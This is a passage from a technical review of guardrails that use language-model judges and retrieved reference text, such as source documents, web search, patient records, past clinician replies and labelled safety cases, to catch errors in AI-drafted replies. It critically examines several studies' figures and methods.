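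With the wrong document, the judge flagged more content overall, both correct and incorrect, and some of the extra flags happened to match real errors. If an operator measured only recall, the wrong document would look like an improvement. The counts in the last column are high partly because each judge ran three times and a flag from any run counted.

Irrelevant text did much less harm when the right source was also present. Adding ten irrelevant documents reduced recall from 92% to 87%. This is a reason for a guardrail to retrieve a few extra passages when the search may have missed the right source, since a missing source does far more harm than some irrelevant text.

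The judge also caught almost as many errors when given only part of the source. In a test on 166 answers, the researchers kept only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which together made up 11% of the source. Recall was 0.908, compared with 0.927 for the full source. False complaints rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per error-free answer.

The 98% is less impressive than it sounds, because the judge's recall was still 0.870 when it received only the other 89% of the source, without the most relevant sentences. However, the number of false complaints nearly tripled. If the shop's guardrail received the returns policy without the sentence about 30 days, it could still flag a draft that allowed 60 days because it found no support for that claim, but it would also flag a correct draft for the same reason.

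The form of the source also affected error detection. When the researchers numbered the source sentences and required the judge to cite one for each error it flagged, false positives fell from 3.36 to 2.88 and recall hardly changed. Asking the judge to restate a long document before checking a summary of it reduced balanced accuracy from 0.700 to 0.665.

### Correct answers as reference text

Many test sets include a correct answer written by a person. On FRANK, adding this answer to the judge's input removed most of the benefit of including the article.

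| What the judge saw | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|
| The summary alone | 0.565 | 80% |
| The summary and a correct reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| The summary and the article | 0.769 | 31% |
| The summary, the article and the reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

Giving the judge the article had raised precision from 0.544 to 0.739, but adding the reference summary lowered it to 0.579, erasing 82% of the gain. Kumar and colleagues think the judge relied on the reference summary because two short texts are easier to compare than a summary and a long article. Two good summaries of the same article can include different facts, so a judge that relies on one will flag accurate sentences in the other.

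For example, a shop might give the judge a sample reply about damaged goods. If the sample doesn't mention that the customer can ask for a replacement cord, the judge may flag a draft that does, even though the shop's policy allows it.

When a question has only one right answer, a reference answer works well. On HaluEval's questions, the judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.919 with the reference answer and 0.852 with the passage. Part of this advantage is trivial, because a correct answer repeats the reference. But the judge also caught slightly more of the wrong answers with the reference answer (88%) than with the passage (85%).

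### A graph built with an entailment model

Kumar and colleagues also tested a check that doesn't use a large language model. It builds a graph whose nodes are the draft's claims, the source's sentences and the requirements the draft must meet. A DeBERTa entailment model scores the links between them, such as whether a source sentence supports or conflicts with a claim. The software then looks for patterns that indicate an error and reports the sentences and scores behind each one.

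On 390 RAGTruth answers, the graph found 92.7% of the marked errors and Gemini found 91.5%. The graph raised 5.6 false alarms per error-free answer, compared with 7.5 for Gemini. It did better than Gemini on text written from structured records but worse on answers to questions. Most of the graph's performance came from combining many comparisons, since the same entailment model had a recall of only 64% when it compared texts in pairs.

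The graph barely distinguished wrong summaries from correct ones. On 200 pairs of summaries from HaluEval, it flagged 96% of the wrong ones and 92% of the correct ones, for a balanced accuracy of 0.522. Summaries reword their sources, and the entailment model classified reworded statements as unsupported. On LLM-AggreFact the graph scored 0.621, well below MiniCheck's score. A shop could use such a graph to check replies that closely follow its policies, but only after testing it on accurate paraphrases.

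### Revising drafts on a judge's advice

Some guardrails send the errors the judge flags back to the model and prompt it to revise the draft. When the judge wrongly flags an error, it delays a good draft and may cause the model to change something that was right.

Kumar and colleagues tested this with IFEval, a set of prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as length, format and the use of certain keywords. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-14B, wrote 1,080 responses and then revised them. In one version of the test, Gemini gave feedback based on both the prompt and the response. In another, it gave feedback based on the response alone. In a third, the models were told to revise without feedback. The researchers ran similar tests on HaluEval's questions and on GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems.

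| | IFEval: requirements met | HaluEval: correct answers | GSM8K: correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Judge without the source or requirements | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Judge with the source or requirements | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Instruction to revise, without feedback | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Feedback from the scoring program | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, feedback from the judge that was given only the response led the models to fix 90 requirements and break 331. The judge had wrongly flagged 185 of the 331, and the other 146 broke as a side effect of edits aimed at something else. When simply told to revise, the models fixed 98 requirements and broke 56. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell over successive rounds of the judge's feedback, from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

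A judge that has no access to the request is unrealistic. In a more realistic version, the judge was given what the user wanted but not the specific requirements, as if an operator had put them in separate instructions to the model. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 points, while an instruction simply to revise the same responses raised it by about 6 points.

These requirements concern form, not facts, so the HaluEval column is more relevant to factual errors. There, the judge saw the question but not the passage, and its feedback lowered accuracy by 3.7 points. Telling the model to revise without feedback lowered it by 3.0 points, so most of the loss may come from revision itself. Gemini's gain with the passage was only 1.3 points, within the margin of error. The passage made a much larger difference with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Accuracy fell by 7.3 points without it and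 rose by 15.7 points with it.

Revision can be risky even without bad advice. On GSM8K, a bare instruction to revise led the model to change many correct solutions, and accuracy fell by 19 points. An operator who wants automatic revision should therefore compare the revised drafts with the originals rather than assume the revisions are better.

### Supplied sources and failed predictions

In all these experiments, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a source they already had, so it never had to search for one. A real guardrail's search will succeed in some cases and fail in others. The results estimate how much reference text can help when the search succeeds, and the test with wrong documents gives some idea of the harm when it fails.

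The researchers wrote down 83 predictions before running the tests. Of the 81 they tested, 32 met the numerical target and 50 went in the predicted direction. Many of the failed predictions used a theory of control systems to estimate the size of an effect. For example, the researchers expected the source text to raise balanced accuracy to at least 0.80 on all three HaluEval tasks, but it did so on only one. The predictions about whether the source text would help on LLM-AggreFact and RAGTruth were mostly correct.

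The authors work at a company, Hosho, and stored their predictions in a private repository without an outside timestamp, so readers can't verify when the authors wrote them. Several tests, including the one with 11% of the source, are single runs with one judge. The LLM-AggreFact comparison is the strongest result because it uses three judges and human labels and doesn't require matching complaints.

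### Searching the web for evidence

A guardrail that isn't given a source has to find its own evidence. SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, was an early system that did this for long answers. Like FActScore, it checks an answer fact by fact, but it searches Google instead of Wikipedia and also checks whether each fact is relevant to the question.

The choice of search engine may matter less than expected. *FactAlign* (2024), which trains models to write more accurate long answers, replaced SAFE's Google search with a search of Wikipedia. Its counts of supported facts per answer had a correlation of 0.93 with SAFE's, and its counts of unsupported facts had a correlation of 0.82. The lower correlation is more relevant to a guardrail, which needs to detect unsupported facts. Two checks can also count the same number of unsupported facts but disagree about which ones they are.

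SAFE handles each fact separately, which leads to many searches. Later systems try to use searches better. According to *MERMAID* (2026), FIRE alternates between searching and checking. *EAVer* (2026) trains one model to group related claims, decide when to search, and reuse evidence it has already found.

Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025), in *SAGE*, measured how much web search helps a judge check short answers to factual questions. The judge first writes a search query from the question, without assuming that the answer is right. It receives up to three short extracts from web pages, summarises them, and notes whether they support the answer and what is still missing. It then writes a better query, and after three rounds it gives a verdict. The comparison was the same judge without search, which had to rely on what it had learned in training.

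Three graduate researchers labelled answers to questions from AmbigQA, whose questions are often ambiguous, and HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts. Badshah and colleagues compared the judges' verdicts with the majority label using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If a judge agreed with people on 90% of answers and the agreement expected by chance were 60%, kappa would be $0.3/0.4=0.75$. In this test, GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers and judged them.

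| | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| One search, extracts given directly to the judge | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| One search, with a summary and a check for gaps | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Three rounds | 0.91 | 0.70 |

A single search accounts for about half of the total gain on AmbigQA and more than half on HotpotQA. The rest comes from how the judge processes the evidence and from further searches. A fourth round made the results worse because the judge had to process more redundant text.

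The choice of search engine made a large difference. With Tavily in place of Google results, a single search gave a kappa of 0.36 on HotpotQA, slightly below the 0.38 without any search. Three rounds of searching raised it to 0.67, making up for most of Tavily's weakness. On AmbigQA, three rounds with Tavily reached only 0.70.

Search helped most when the judge was unlikely to have learned the answer in training. On FreshQA, which tests for outdated knowledge, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy as a judge rose from 64% to 81%, averaged over answers from three models. On TriviaQA, it rose only from 84% to 87%, and search did not improve Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy. GPT-4 labeled each answer in these tests by comparing it with a reference answer. All the judges are old models. Newer ones have learned more facts, so search may now help less with well-known facts, but their training still can't cover later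 events.

Without search, the judges in Badshah and colleagues' tests accepted too many wrong answers, whereas those in Kumar and colleagues' tests on RAGTruth and FRANK flagged too many correct ones. This may be because Badshah and colleagues asked whether an answer was correct, while Kumar and colleagues gave the judge a list of error types to look for. Both sets of judges were guessing, and giving them evidence reduced their bias.

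*Multi-Sourced, Multi-Agent Evidence Retrieval for Fact-Checking* (2026) describes missing evidence and failed searches as primary causes of fact-checking mistakes. These causes were a smaller problem for SAGE. Incomplete evidence caused 15 of the 100 disagreements examined between SAGE and people. In 32, the judge had accurate evidence but reasoned badly, much as Pavlíček and colleagues' judge did, and in another 23 it misunderstood the question.

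SAGE doesn't assess how reliable a website is, so it can make errors when several pages repeat the same mistake. The test questions are also public, and a search might find pages that discuss the dataset's answers, which would make the task easier than checking a new draft. Each check cost less than half a cent but took 26 seconds on average, compared with less than 2 seconds without search. When a customer is waiting for a reply, that delay is a good reason to search only when a claim is doubtful.

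### Checking clinical text against patient records

*VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks statements about a patient against the patient's own records, since web search can't show whether a particular patient had surgery last week. The researchers tested it on summaries of hospital stays for 100 patients, some written by doctors and some by the language model Llama 3.1 70B.

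VeriFact splits the summary and the patient's notes into short statements. For each statement in the summary, it combines embedding search with a form of keyword search, reranks the results and gives a judge up to 50 statements from the notes. The judge decides whether the notes support the statement, fail to support it or don't address it. In one case, a summary attributed a patient's breathing tube to worsening septic shock. The notes showed that the tube was for a procedure, and VeriFact flagged the statement.

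Chung and colleagues varied the number of retrieved statements from 5 to 50, which affected the results more than any other setting they tried. Agreement with clinicians was still rising at 50, the most their hardware could handle. They didn't test a judge without the records, but such a test would mean little because a model can't know a patient's private history.

Three clinicians labelled each of the 13,290 statements, and the majority label served as the correct answer. These results are for summaries written by the language model.

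| | Two clinicians agreed | VeriFact agreed with the majority |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts | 88.5% | 88.8% |
| Whole sentences | 84.7% | 92.7% |

Chung and colleagues compare the 92.7% with the 88.5% and suggest that VeriFact is better at this task than the average clinician. But the 92.7% is for whole sentences and the 88.5% for single facts. The two columns also measure different things, because a person agrees more often with a majority than with one colleague. If at least two of the three clinicians always agree, and any two of them agree at an average rate of $a$, then the average clinician matches the majority at a rate of

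$$\frac{1+a}{2}.$$

This gives about 94% for single facts and 92% for whole sentences. By this estimate, VeriFact did worse than the average clinician on single facts and about equally well on sentences. The estimate favours the clinicians somewhat, because each clinician's own label counts towards the majority. VeriFact's figures are also favourable, because they are for the best of many settings, chosen after the results were known.

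The published version of the study reports a slightly higher agreement of 93.2%, according to Open Source For You's *Open VeriFact-BHC From Stanford Sets New Standard For Verifying Clinical AI Text*. The final dataset has 13,070 statements and includes verdicts from nine judge models (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026, *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC*).

High agreement is also easier to reach when most statements are correct, as they were in the model's summaries. VeriFact was good at recognising supported statements but poor at distinguishing unsupported ones from those the notes didn't address. In one of its best versions, it never used the "not addressed" label for sentences from the model's summaries.

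The same language model wrote those summaries, extracted the statements and judged them. It may therefore have repeated its own misreadings of the notes when it checked the statements.

VeriFact agreed with the clinicians less often on summaries written by doctors, who had information that the notes lacked, such as bedside conversations and records from other wards. Even when the two negative labels were merged, agreement was only about 79% of statements. A hospital could see a similar drop in agreement if doctors edited a model's draft to add what they knew. For a new patient whose earlier records are still at another hospital, VeriFact would find no support for many true statements.

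## Past human replies as reference text: the patient-message study

A reply to a patient can be wrong even if nothing in the patient's record contradicts it. Suppose a patient asks for a repeat prescription and the draft reply promises that the doctor will send it today. If the clinic passes all such requests to a pharmacist, the draft is wrong. The staff may all know this procedure even if no one has written it down. Chen and colleagues tried to supply this kind of knowledge by giving a judge the same clinician's past replies to similar messages. They call the method Retrieval-Augmented Error Checking, or RAEC.

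### The archive and the 59 error codes

The messages came from Stanford Health Care's patient portal, where a language model drafts replies for clinicians to edit. The researchers extracted 246,588 message threads from October 2024 to January 2025. After removing duplicates, system messages and incomplete records, they had 146,681 sets, each containing a patient's message, the model's draft and the clinician's final reply. The sets cover 11 specialties, including family medicine and oncology.

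Physicians and researchers first listed 37 kinds of error that a draft might contain. OpenAI's o3-mini then applied the list to 1,000 message sets and proposed 13 more codes for errors it didn't cover. A physician reviewed the codes, and the team merged duplicates and split codes that were too broad. The final scheme has 59 codes in 24 groups and five domains: clinical reasoning, communication quality and readability, privacy and security, bias and stigmatization, and accessibility.

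The codes cover several types of error. Using another patient's data is a factual error, failing to send someone for urgent care is a safety error, and a lack of empathy is neither. Chen and colleagues compared results for individual codes but didn't publish them, so the published study doesn't show whether past replies helped more with factual errors or with safety errors.

### Retrieving similar messages

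RAEC embeds patient messages with all-mpnet-base-v2, a general-purpose embedding model. For each new message, it considers only past messages to the same clinician, in the same department and specialty. It ranks these by cosine similarity to the new message and gives the judge the top five, along with the clinician's replies.

The paper doesn't mention a minimum similarity for retrieved replies, so the judge may receive replies about something else if a clinician has answered few messages like the new one. A clinician who has just joined the hospital has no past replies to retrieve. As in other embedding searches, a message that raises several topics or contains a negation may also get poor matches.

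A physician reviewed the search results for 56 messages and gave them an average usefulness of 0.86. The paper describes this figure both as the share of retrieved pairs that were helpful and as the share of messages with helpful results. The physician also ranked each set of five by helpfulness, and the researchers compared this order with the similarity ranking using Kendall's τ:

$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

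Here $C$ is the number of pairs of precedents that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. Five precedents form ten pairs, so the average of 0.77 means the rankings agreed on almost nine pairs in ten, which is high for a matter of opinion. The paper calls the physician's task "re-ranking" but doesn't state whether the list was already in order of similarity. If it was, the physician may have left much of it unchanged.

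### The two-stage judge

The judge works in two stages. It first classifies the draft as containing an error or not, and gives a reason. If it finds an error, it receives the 59 codes and selects those that apply, with a confidence score and a justification for each. A draft that passes the first stage gets no codes, so the second stage can't catch errors the first one missed.

Chen and colleagues ran the judge with and without precedents. Both versions received the patient's message, the draft and information from the record, such as the last clinical note. The version with precedents also received up to five past exchanges as background, without instructions to imitate them or compare the draft with them directly. Chen and colleagues don't name the language model they used as the judge.

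### Agreement with a physician

A physician labelled 100 drafts using the same codes. In this table, exact agreement means the judge and the physician gave a draft the same set of codes, or both gave it none.

| | Without precedents | With precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement on codes | 33% | 50% |
| Precision | 0.227 | 0.440 |
| Recall | 0.294 | 0.578 |
| F1 | 0.256 | 0.500 |

The physician assigned 102 codes. Without precedents, the judge assigned 30 of them and 102 that the physician had not. With precedents, it assigned 59 of the physician's codes and 75 others. Agreement on the five domains alone also rose with precedents, from 45% to 56%.

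The 50% exact agreement is only seven points higher than the 43% that a guardrail would have scored by passing every draft, since the physician found no error in 43 of them. Passing every draft would also have scored well above the judge without precedents.

An operator deciding whether to hold back a draft mainly needs to know whether it contains any error. The physician flagged 57 drafts, the judge without precedents flagged 43, and the judge with precedents flagged 36. The paper doesn't report how many drafts these groups share, but its tables limit the possible overlap.

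| | Without precedents | With precedents |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed drafts flagged, out of 57 | 23 to 33 | 29 to 36 |
| Error-free drafts flagged, out of 43 | 10 to 20 | 0 to 7 |

The limit of 33, for example, follows from the exact agreements. Because 57 and 43 add to 100, the number of drafts that both the physician and the judge flagged must equal the number that neither flagged. Every draft that neither flagged counts as an exact agreement, and there were only 33 exact agreements.

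The precedents therefore reduced false alarms on error-free drafts but may not have helped the judge find more of the flawed ones. Kumar and colleagues' experiments with source documents also gave better evidence for fewer false alarms than for higher recall. Even with precedents, the judge passed at least 21 drafts in which the physician found an error.

The judge with precedents assigned an average of 3.7 codes to each draft it flagged, while the physician assigned an average of 1.8 to each flawed draft. At least 29 of the judge's 36 flagged drafts contained an error, so a clinician who opens one will usually find something wrong, but perhaps not what the judge described.

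### Missed workflow errors

The judge flagged a different mix of problems from the physician, with or without precedents. The physician found clinical reasoning errors in 54 drafts and communication errors in 16. With precedents, the judge found clinical reasoning errors in 36 drafts and communication errors in 32.

The judge was particularly weak at detecting breaches of local workflow, and the physician flagged many more of them. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the hospital not always documenting its procedures. But they also report that the judge sometimes missed breaches even when the retrieved replies contained examples of the right procedure. This is disappointing, because local procedure is what past replies should be best at conveying. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists workflow among the areas where retrieval improved error detection.

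One possible reason is that the judge had to infer a rule from a few examples. If three past replies send patients to the pharmacist, this could be the clinic's policy or a coincidence. A prompt that asked the judge to identify the usual procedure and then compare the draft with it might work better, but the researchers didn't test one.

The judge also flagged clear drafts as ambiguous or contradictory. Adding precedents reduced this problem. On the same 1,570 drafts, the relative frequency of this code fell from 28% to 22.7%, and the total number of codes fell from 1,170 to 1,025. But "lack of empathy" rose from 6.7% to 8.6%, and "message too short" rose from 5.8% to 7.9%. The researchers suspect that the clinicians' writing style caused these increases. If so, the judge may have marked some drafts as faulty because they didn't sound like the clinician.

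Clinicians had used only 132 of the 1,570 drafts. The judge with precedents flagged 0.27 errors per used draft and 0.69 per discarded draft, and the researchers treat this difference as a check that its labels make sense. But the comparison is partly circular because the judge was given the clinician's earlier replies. A draft in that clinician's style could be both more likely to be used and less likely to be flagged.

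Some omissions were slightly more common in the used drafts, including missed escalation of care, which was 1.1 percentage points higher. These are the errors a guardrail most needs to catch, because a clinician who is satisfied with a draft may not notice what is missing. But the judge found only 36 errors in the used drafts, so a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

### The sample and the physician's labels

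The researchers chose the 100 drafts so that the guardrail had flagged about half of them. In the full set of 1,570, the judge with precedents flagged only 20%. This sampling should have little effect on precision, but it inflates recall because it leaves out many drafts that the guardrail passed, including flawed ones. If the judge's passed drafts were flawed as often in the full set as in the sample, the judge would catch roughly 31% to 43% of flawed drafts in ordinary use, compared with 51% to 63% in the sample.

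All the labels came from one physician, and physicians often disagree about errors. *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting* (Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which two physicians agreed only 69% of the time on whether a clinical note contained an error. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians rated AI-drafted replies to 51 messages at the Mayo Clinic. Average agreement between pairs of clinicians, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.61 for empathy and 0.58 for completeness but only 0.25 for correctness. A second physician at Stanford might have assigned quite different codes, which would have changed the judge's scores.

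The published counts also contain a discrepancy. For each version of the judge, the researchers sorted every combination of draft and code into correct flags, false flags, misses and correct passes. These add up to 3,700 without precedents and 3,600 with them, although both versions judged the same 100 drafts. The totals correspond to 37 and 36 codes per draft, so the researchers probably counted only codes that appeared at least once in each comparison. The discrepancy doesn't affect precision, recall or F1, which don't use the number of correct passes.

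### No comparison with random precedents

The judge with precedents received more text and five examples of how the clinician writes. Either difference could have changed its verdicts, even if the examples had nothing to do with the patient's question. Chen and colleagues would have needed a third version of the judge, given five random replies from the same clinician, to find out whether similarity matters.

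Ahmed and colleagues did include such a control in a related task. They asked GPT-4.1 whether each of 925 clinical notes had an error. About half of the notes contained one planted error. The recall figures in this table are calculated from the other two columns.

| Examples in the prompt | Accuracy | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.1% | 64% | 27.7% |
| Ten random notes | 71.2% | 67% | 24.4% |
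| Ten similar notes | 72.9% | 67% | 21.1% |

Random examples produced about two thirds of the gain in accuracy and half of the reduction in false positives. Choosing similar examples reduced false positives further but didn't improve recall. The example notes came with labels and corrections, while the Stanford precedents were only past exchanges, so the proportions could differ there. Still, part of the improvement at Stanford may have come from having any examples at all.

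The choice of embedding model may matter as well. Ahmed and colleagues tried all-mpnet-base-v2 and got better corrections with OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large.

### Could the judge see the real reply?

Chen and colleagues took their test messages from the same collection that they embedded for the search. They don't state whether they removed each test message from the collection before searching for similar ones. If they didn't, the closest match to each message would have been the message itself, with a similarity of 1, and the judge would have received the clinician's actual reply, which wouldn't exist yet in live use.

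The physician who reviewed the search results would probably have noticed identical messages, so the researchers may well have excluded them. But the archive could still have contained replies written after the test message, including later ones to the same patient. A better test would search only replies written before each test message.

### The published version and later work

The study first appeared as a preprint in September 2025 and then in the proceedings of the Pacific Symposium on Biocomputing 2026. The results are the same in both, including the mismatched totals. The preprint's introduction put the rate of clinically consequential errors at one third to one half of model outputs, while the published version says only that models can make such errors. The published version also adds two limitations: the study relied on one physician, and the hospital has not yet put the guardrail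 into live use. Chen and colleagues plan to recruit more physicians and measure how well they agree.

Chen presented the work at a medical informatics conference in May 2026, and the abstract in AMIA's *Inbox and Asynchronous Care* (2026) gives the same figures. No replication or deployment appears to have been published since. Another talk in the same session covered five primary care networks that had tried AI-drafted replies. Clinicians there used 8.6% to 10.9% of the drafts, similar to Stanford's 8.4%, and complained about the drafts' accuracy, length and voice.

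Drafts may also have improved since the study. In Cao and colleagues' comparison, clinicians thought that about 28% of drafts from Epic, which makes the hospital's record system, needed no editing, compared with about 70% of drafts from the hospital's own systems, which searched the patient's records first. A hospital with better drafts would have fewer errors to catch, so it would need to test the guardrail again on its own messages.

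### What a past reply can and can't show

A past reply is good evidence of local practice, such as whether a doctor prefers to discuss test results by phone, but weak evidence about the current patient. A doctor's advice to one patient to take ibuprofen for back pain could harm another patient who has kidney disease.

Clinicians also answer the same message differently. For *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026), Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues had three clinicians each reply to 40 messages, and measured how well one clinician's reply would serve as a draft for another. The content of the replies matched with an F1 of only 0.24. F1 was 0.62 when the researchers compared only general themes, such as empathy or logistics, and 0.06 for contingency plans, which tell the patient what to do if something changes, for example to call the clinic if they feel dizzy. Some clinicians told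 the researchers that the benefits of such plans don't outweigh the burden on patients.

This makes RAEC's filter by clinician both useful and risky. It prevents the judge from holding one doctor to another's habits. But Stanford's scheme counts it as an error to leave out safety-net instructions, which are much like contingency plans. If a doctor never includes them, all five precedents will lack them, and the judge may treat the omission as normal.

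The archive can also contain mistakes. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation in which all but one of the physicians sent at least one AI-drafted reply that contained an error. If a hospital archives such replies as the clinicians' own, a judge may later treat the same error as accepted practice. This was probably rare at Stanford, where clinicians used so few drafts, but it would become more common if they used more.

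Even a correct reply can go out of date. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, which tested models built on past replies at Vanderbilt University Medical Center, notes that such replies don't reflect later changes in clinical guidelines. Stanford's archive covered only three months, which limits this problem but also leaves fewer past replies to rare questions.

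A draft also isn't wrong just because it differs from what a person wrote. *SkillForge* (2026), a study of AI agents for cloud technical support, gives its judge the human agent's actual reply but also accepts a different answer if it correctly solves the problem and is consistent with how the case ended. That works for evaluating old cases, but a guardrail has to check a draft before the outcome is known. For medical facts and safety, it therefore needs current guidelines and the patient's record alongside the past replies.

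## Checking for safety errors with retrieved examples and rules

In a safety check, the reference text is either a rule or a labelled case. A rule might be the shop's ban on describing damaged appliances as safe. A labelled case might be an old reply that approved a toaster with a frayed lead, which staff marked as unsafe. The guardrail decides whether the draft breaks the rule or resembles the case, rather than whether a source supports the draft.

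If a safety check fails to retrieve the rule against a dangerous claim, it may pass a bad draft. A factual check has the opposite problem, because it flags a good draft when it can't find the passage that supports a true claim.

Language models learn a good deal about safety in training, so a model acting as a judge can recognise instructions for building a bomb without a reference document. It needs a document to detect a breach of one shop's rule against giving advice on rewiring plugs. Retrieval should therefore help most with rules specific to an organisation.

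### Class-RAG

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2024) described *Class-RAG*, an early system that judges text by comparing it with labelled cases. They built it at Meta and tested it on prompts for image generators, so their results don't directly measure how well it would check drafts.

The system has a library of example prompts, each with an embedding, a label of safe or unsafe, and a short explanation of the label by a larger model. For a new prompt, the system retrieves the two most similar safe examples and the two most similar unsafe ones. A classifier based on Llama 3 8B takes the prompt and these four examples as input and estimates the probability that the prompt is unsafe.

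Retrieving both safe and unsafe examples is useful because safe and unsafe texts can be very similar. For the kettle draft, the unsafe examples might be replies that approved a frayed lead and a cracked plug, and the safe ones might be replies that approved a scratched lid and a faded cord. The classifier can then look for differences between the two groups.

The researchers compared Class-RAG with the same Llama model trained without retrieved examples. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, which averages precision over all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. Both models scored 1.000 on ordinary prompts from CoPro, the dataset used for training. When the average also included eight kinds of disguised prompt, such as ones with typos or extra spaces, Class-RAG scored 0.938 and the plain model 0.908. On a second test set, chosen to differ from the training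 data, the scores were closer, at 0.920 for Class-RAG and 0.915 for the plain model.

Retrieval helped far more when the researchers added examples from a new source. On I2P++, a dataset unlike the training data, the average score rose as they added more examples to the original library of 7,050.

| Examples added | Average score on I2P++ |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.235 |
| 212 | 0.501 |
| 425 | 0.554 |
| 850 | 0.577 |
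| 1,691 | 0.677 |

The first 212 examples account for 60% of the gain. However, the added examples came from the same datasets as the test prompts. In addition, all the safe prompts in I2P++ are photo captions, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the style of captions from the examples.

Class-RAG scored lower with poorly matched examples than with none. On I2P++, it averaged 0.303 with no examples and 0.235 with four examples from the original library. On Unsafe Diffusion, the other new dataset, the scores were 0.932 without examples and 0.914 with them.

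An operator can change Class-RAG's behaviour in minutes to hours by editing the library, whereas retraining a model takes days or weeks. To test how closely the classifier follows its examples, Chen, Shen and colleagues reversed every label in the library and removed the explanations. The classifier's output then changed for 99.5% of the safe prompts but only 12.3% of the unsafe ones. The researchers attribute the difference to Llama 3's safety training. Adding a prohibition is therefore easy, but permitting something the model already classifies as unsafe may require retraining.

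*CARO* (2026), a later study of content moderation, criticises Class-RAG for being unable to produce new analogies for cases unlike those in its library. *RAR* (2025) describes a simpler design that adds examples of harmful questions to an ordinary RAG collection and rejects a user's question if the search returns enough of them.

### Precedents that vote

Class-RAG still needs a language model to read the examples. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, replaced that step with a vote. Their system, CaseLaw, retrieves the 16 cases most similar to a new post on the social network Xiaohongshu. Each case has its own similarity threshold $\tau_i$, which determines whether the case may vote. The number of votes for a label $\ell$ is

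$$n_\ell=\text{number of retrieved cases } i \text{ with label } \ell \text{ and } \cos(x,c_i)\ge\tau_i,$$

where $x$ is the embedding of the post and $c_i$ that of the case. The label with the most votes wins. If no case reaches its threshold, a person reviews the post.

Applied to the kettle draft with only four retrieved cases, the vote might look like this.

| Past reply | Label | Similarity | Threshold | Vote |
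|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toaster with a frayed lead is fine to use | Unsafe | 0.84 | 0.75 | Unsafe |
| Kettle with a cracked plug is fine to use | Unsafe | 0.88 | 0.80 | Unsafe |
| Kettle with a scratched lid is fine to use | Safe | 0.86 | 0.90 | None |
| Kettle with a faded cord is fine to use | Safe | 0.87 | 0.85 | Safe |

The vote is two to one that the draft is unsafe. The reply about the scratched lid has a high threshold because many dangerous drafts would resemble it. Similarity works better here than it did for factual errors because people have already judged the cases, and the score is only needed to find the right ones.

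On 2,000 posts, half of them unsafe, CaseLaw caught 65% of the unsafe posts when it embedded the raw text. It caught 85% when a specially trained model first picked out the risky phrases and summarised the post's main claim. A guardrail for drafts would probably need a similar step, because one dangerous sentence has little effect on the embedding of a long reply.

The main test used 50,000 posts about hostility between men and women, which moderators had sorted into four risk levels. Recall in this table is the average over the four levels, so guessing would score 25%. The averages for the two Qwen rows are calculated from the paper's results for each level.

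| | Original policy | After a policy change |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 with the written policy | 50% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5 with retrieved cases, labels never updated | 65% | 54% |
| Class-RAG | 79% | 66% |
| CaseLaw | 84% | 83% |

The same language model did better with retrieved cases than with the written policy, at least on a subject whose boundaries are hard to put into words. The policy change altered the labels of 10,000 posts, and CaseLaw kept its accuracy because Lu and colleagues updated the affected labels in its library of 40,000 cases. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of those cases needed new labels. Lu and colleagues don't make clear whether Class-RAG's library got the same update, so outdated labels may explain its 13-point fall. A system like this can avoid retraining after a policy change only if someone relabels the affected cases.

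### Written policy or labelled examples

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) compared policies with examples more directly. They labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and asked several models to find the ones that broke its rules. They gave the models Bluesky's policy in one version, and ten past posts for each type of violation plus ten safe posts in another.

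The best model, Gemini 3.5, reached an F1 of 0.60 with the policy and 0.59 with examples on 1,000 randomly chosen posts. Bluesky's own moderation system scored 0.22. Only 2.7% of these posts, fewer than 30, were unsafe, which is too few to show whether the policy or the examples work better. Labelling all the posts with Gemini cost 2.7 times as much with examples as with the policy, partly because the example posts contained images.

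The choice of examples had a larger effect. The researchers tried random posts, typical posts for each violation, and the posts most similar to the one under review. Typical posts worked best for most models. Retrieving similar posts, as Class-RAG does, made F1 much worse because the models flagged too many harmless posts, often as rude.

A likely reason is that the retrieved posts were all violations. The safe examples came from a separate collection of posts by verified organisations, such as news media and universities. The model would therefore see a harmless joke alongside ten similar jokes that moderators had punished and safe posts that looked nothing like it. Class-RAG avoids this by retrieving similar examples that are safe as well as similar examples that are unsafe. If a shop archived only its rejected replies, its guardrail might likewise start rejecting every reply about a damaged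 kettle.

Adding specific rules and exceptions to the policy's short definitions of each violation also reduced false alarms, roughly halving the share of posts that models flagged. But when Majumdar and colleagues asked two of the models to quote the rules behind their verdicts on the 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, each cited only about half of the 177 rules. This suggests that a guardrail could retrieve just the few rules that apply to each draft.

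### Retrieving the rules that apply

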